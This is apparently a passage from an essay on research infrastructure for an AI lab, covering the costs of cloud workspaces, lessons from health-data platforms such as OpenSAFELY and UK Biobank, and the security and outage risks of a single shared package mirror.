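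Workspaces cost more than a delay setting. If a machine without a GPU costs $0.50 an hour, running it for eight hours on each of 230 working days costs $920 a year. If a researcher's time is worth $300 an hour, one extra minute of waiting each working day costs $1,150 a year, so the lab should pay for fast machines and short start-up times. GPU workspaces can waste more money. At $2 an hour, one costs $3,680 a year if it runs only during working hours and $17,520 if nobody ever switches it off.

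Health researchers have worked in similar environments for years. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for analysing patient records, has researchers write their code using dummy data. The platform runs the code on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on half a million volunteers, has moved researchers to a cloud platform where they pay for the computing they use.

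Researchers can do complex work on these platforms without local copies of the data, but that doesn't mean they like working this way, since they often have no other way to use the records. The platforms also protect patients' data from the researchers themselves, which is why staff check results. An AI lab that reviewed every output would slow down researchers who run dozens of experiments a day, so it should reserve such reviews for model weights and other highly sensitive data.

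### One mirror for everyone

If every researcher installs from one mirror, an intruder who controls it can infect the whole lab, just as the intruder in Cursor's extension cache could reach many users. Lock files protect versions whose hashes the lab recorded before the break-in. For new versions, a separate system should compare the mirror's hashes with those on the public registry. That comparison can't detect a release that was malicious when its publisher uploaded it.

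The workspace platform is an even more valuable target because it can issue tokens for every project. A lab can run a separate platform for work on model weights, with different administrators and no shared credentials, but each additional platform needs its own updates and monitoring. The Goldacre Review, a 2022 report for the British government on the use of health data, recommended a small number of well-built platforms.

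An outage of the main mirror can also stop the whole lab. Keeping a read-only copy of approved packages elsewhere lets researchers rebuild their environments while the mirror is down. Without that copy, they may go back to installing directly from PyPI, which bypasses the delay and checks.
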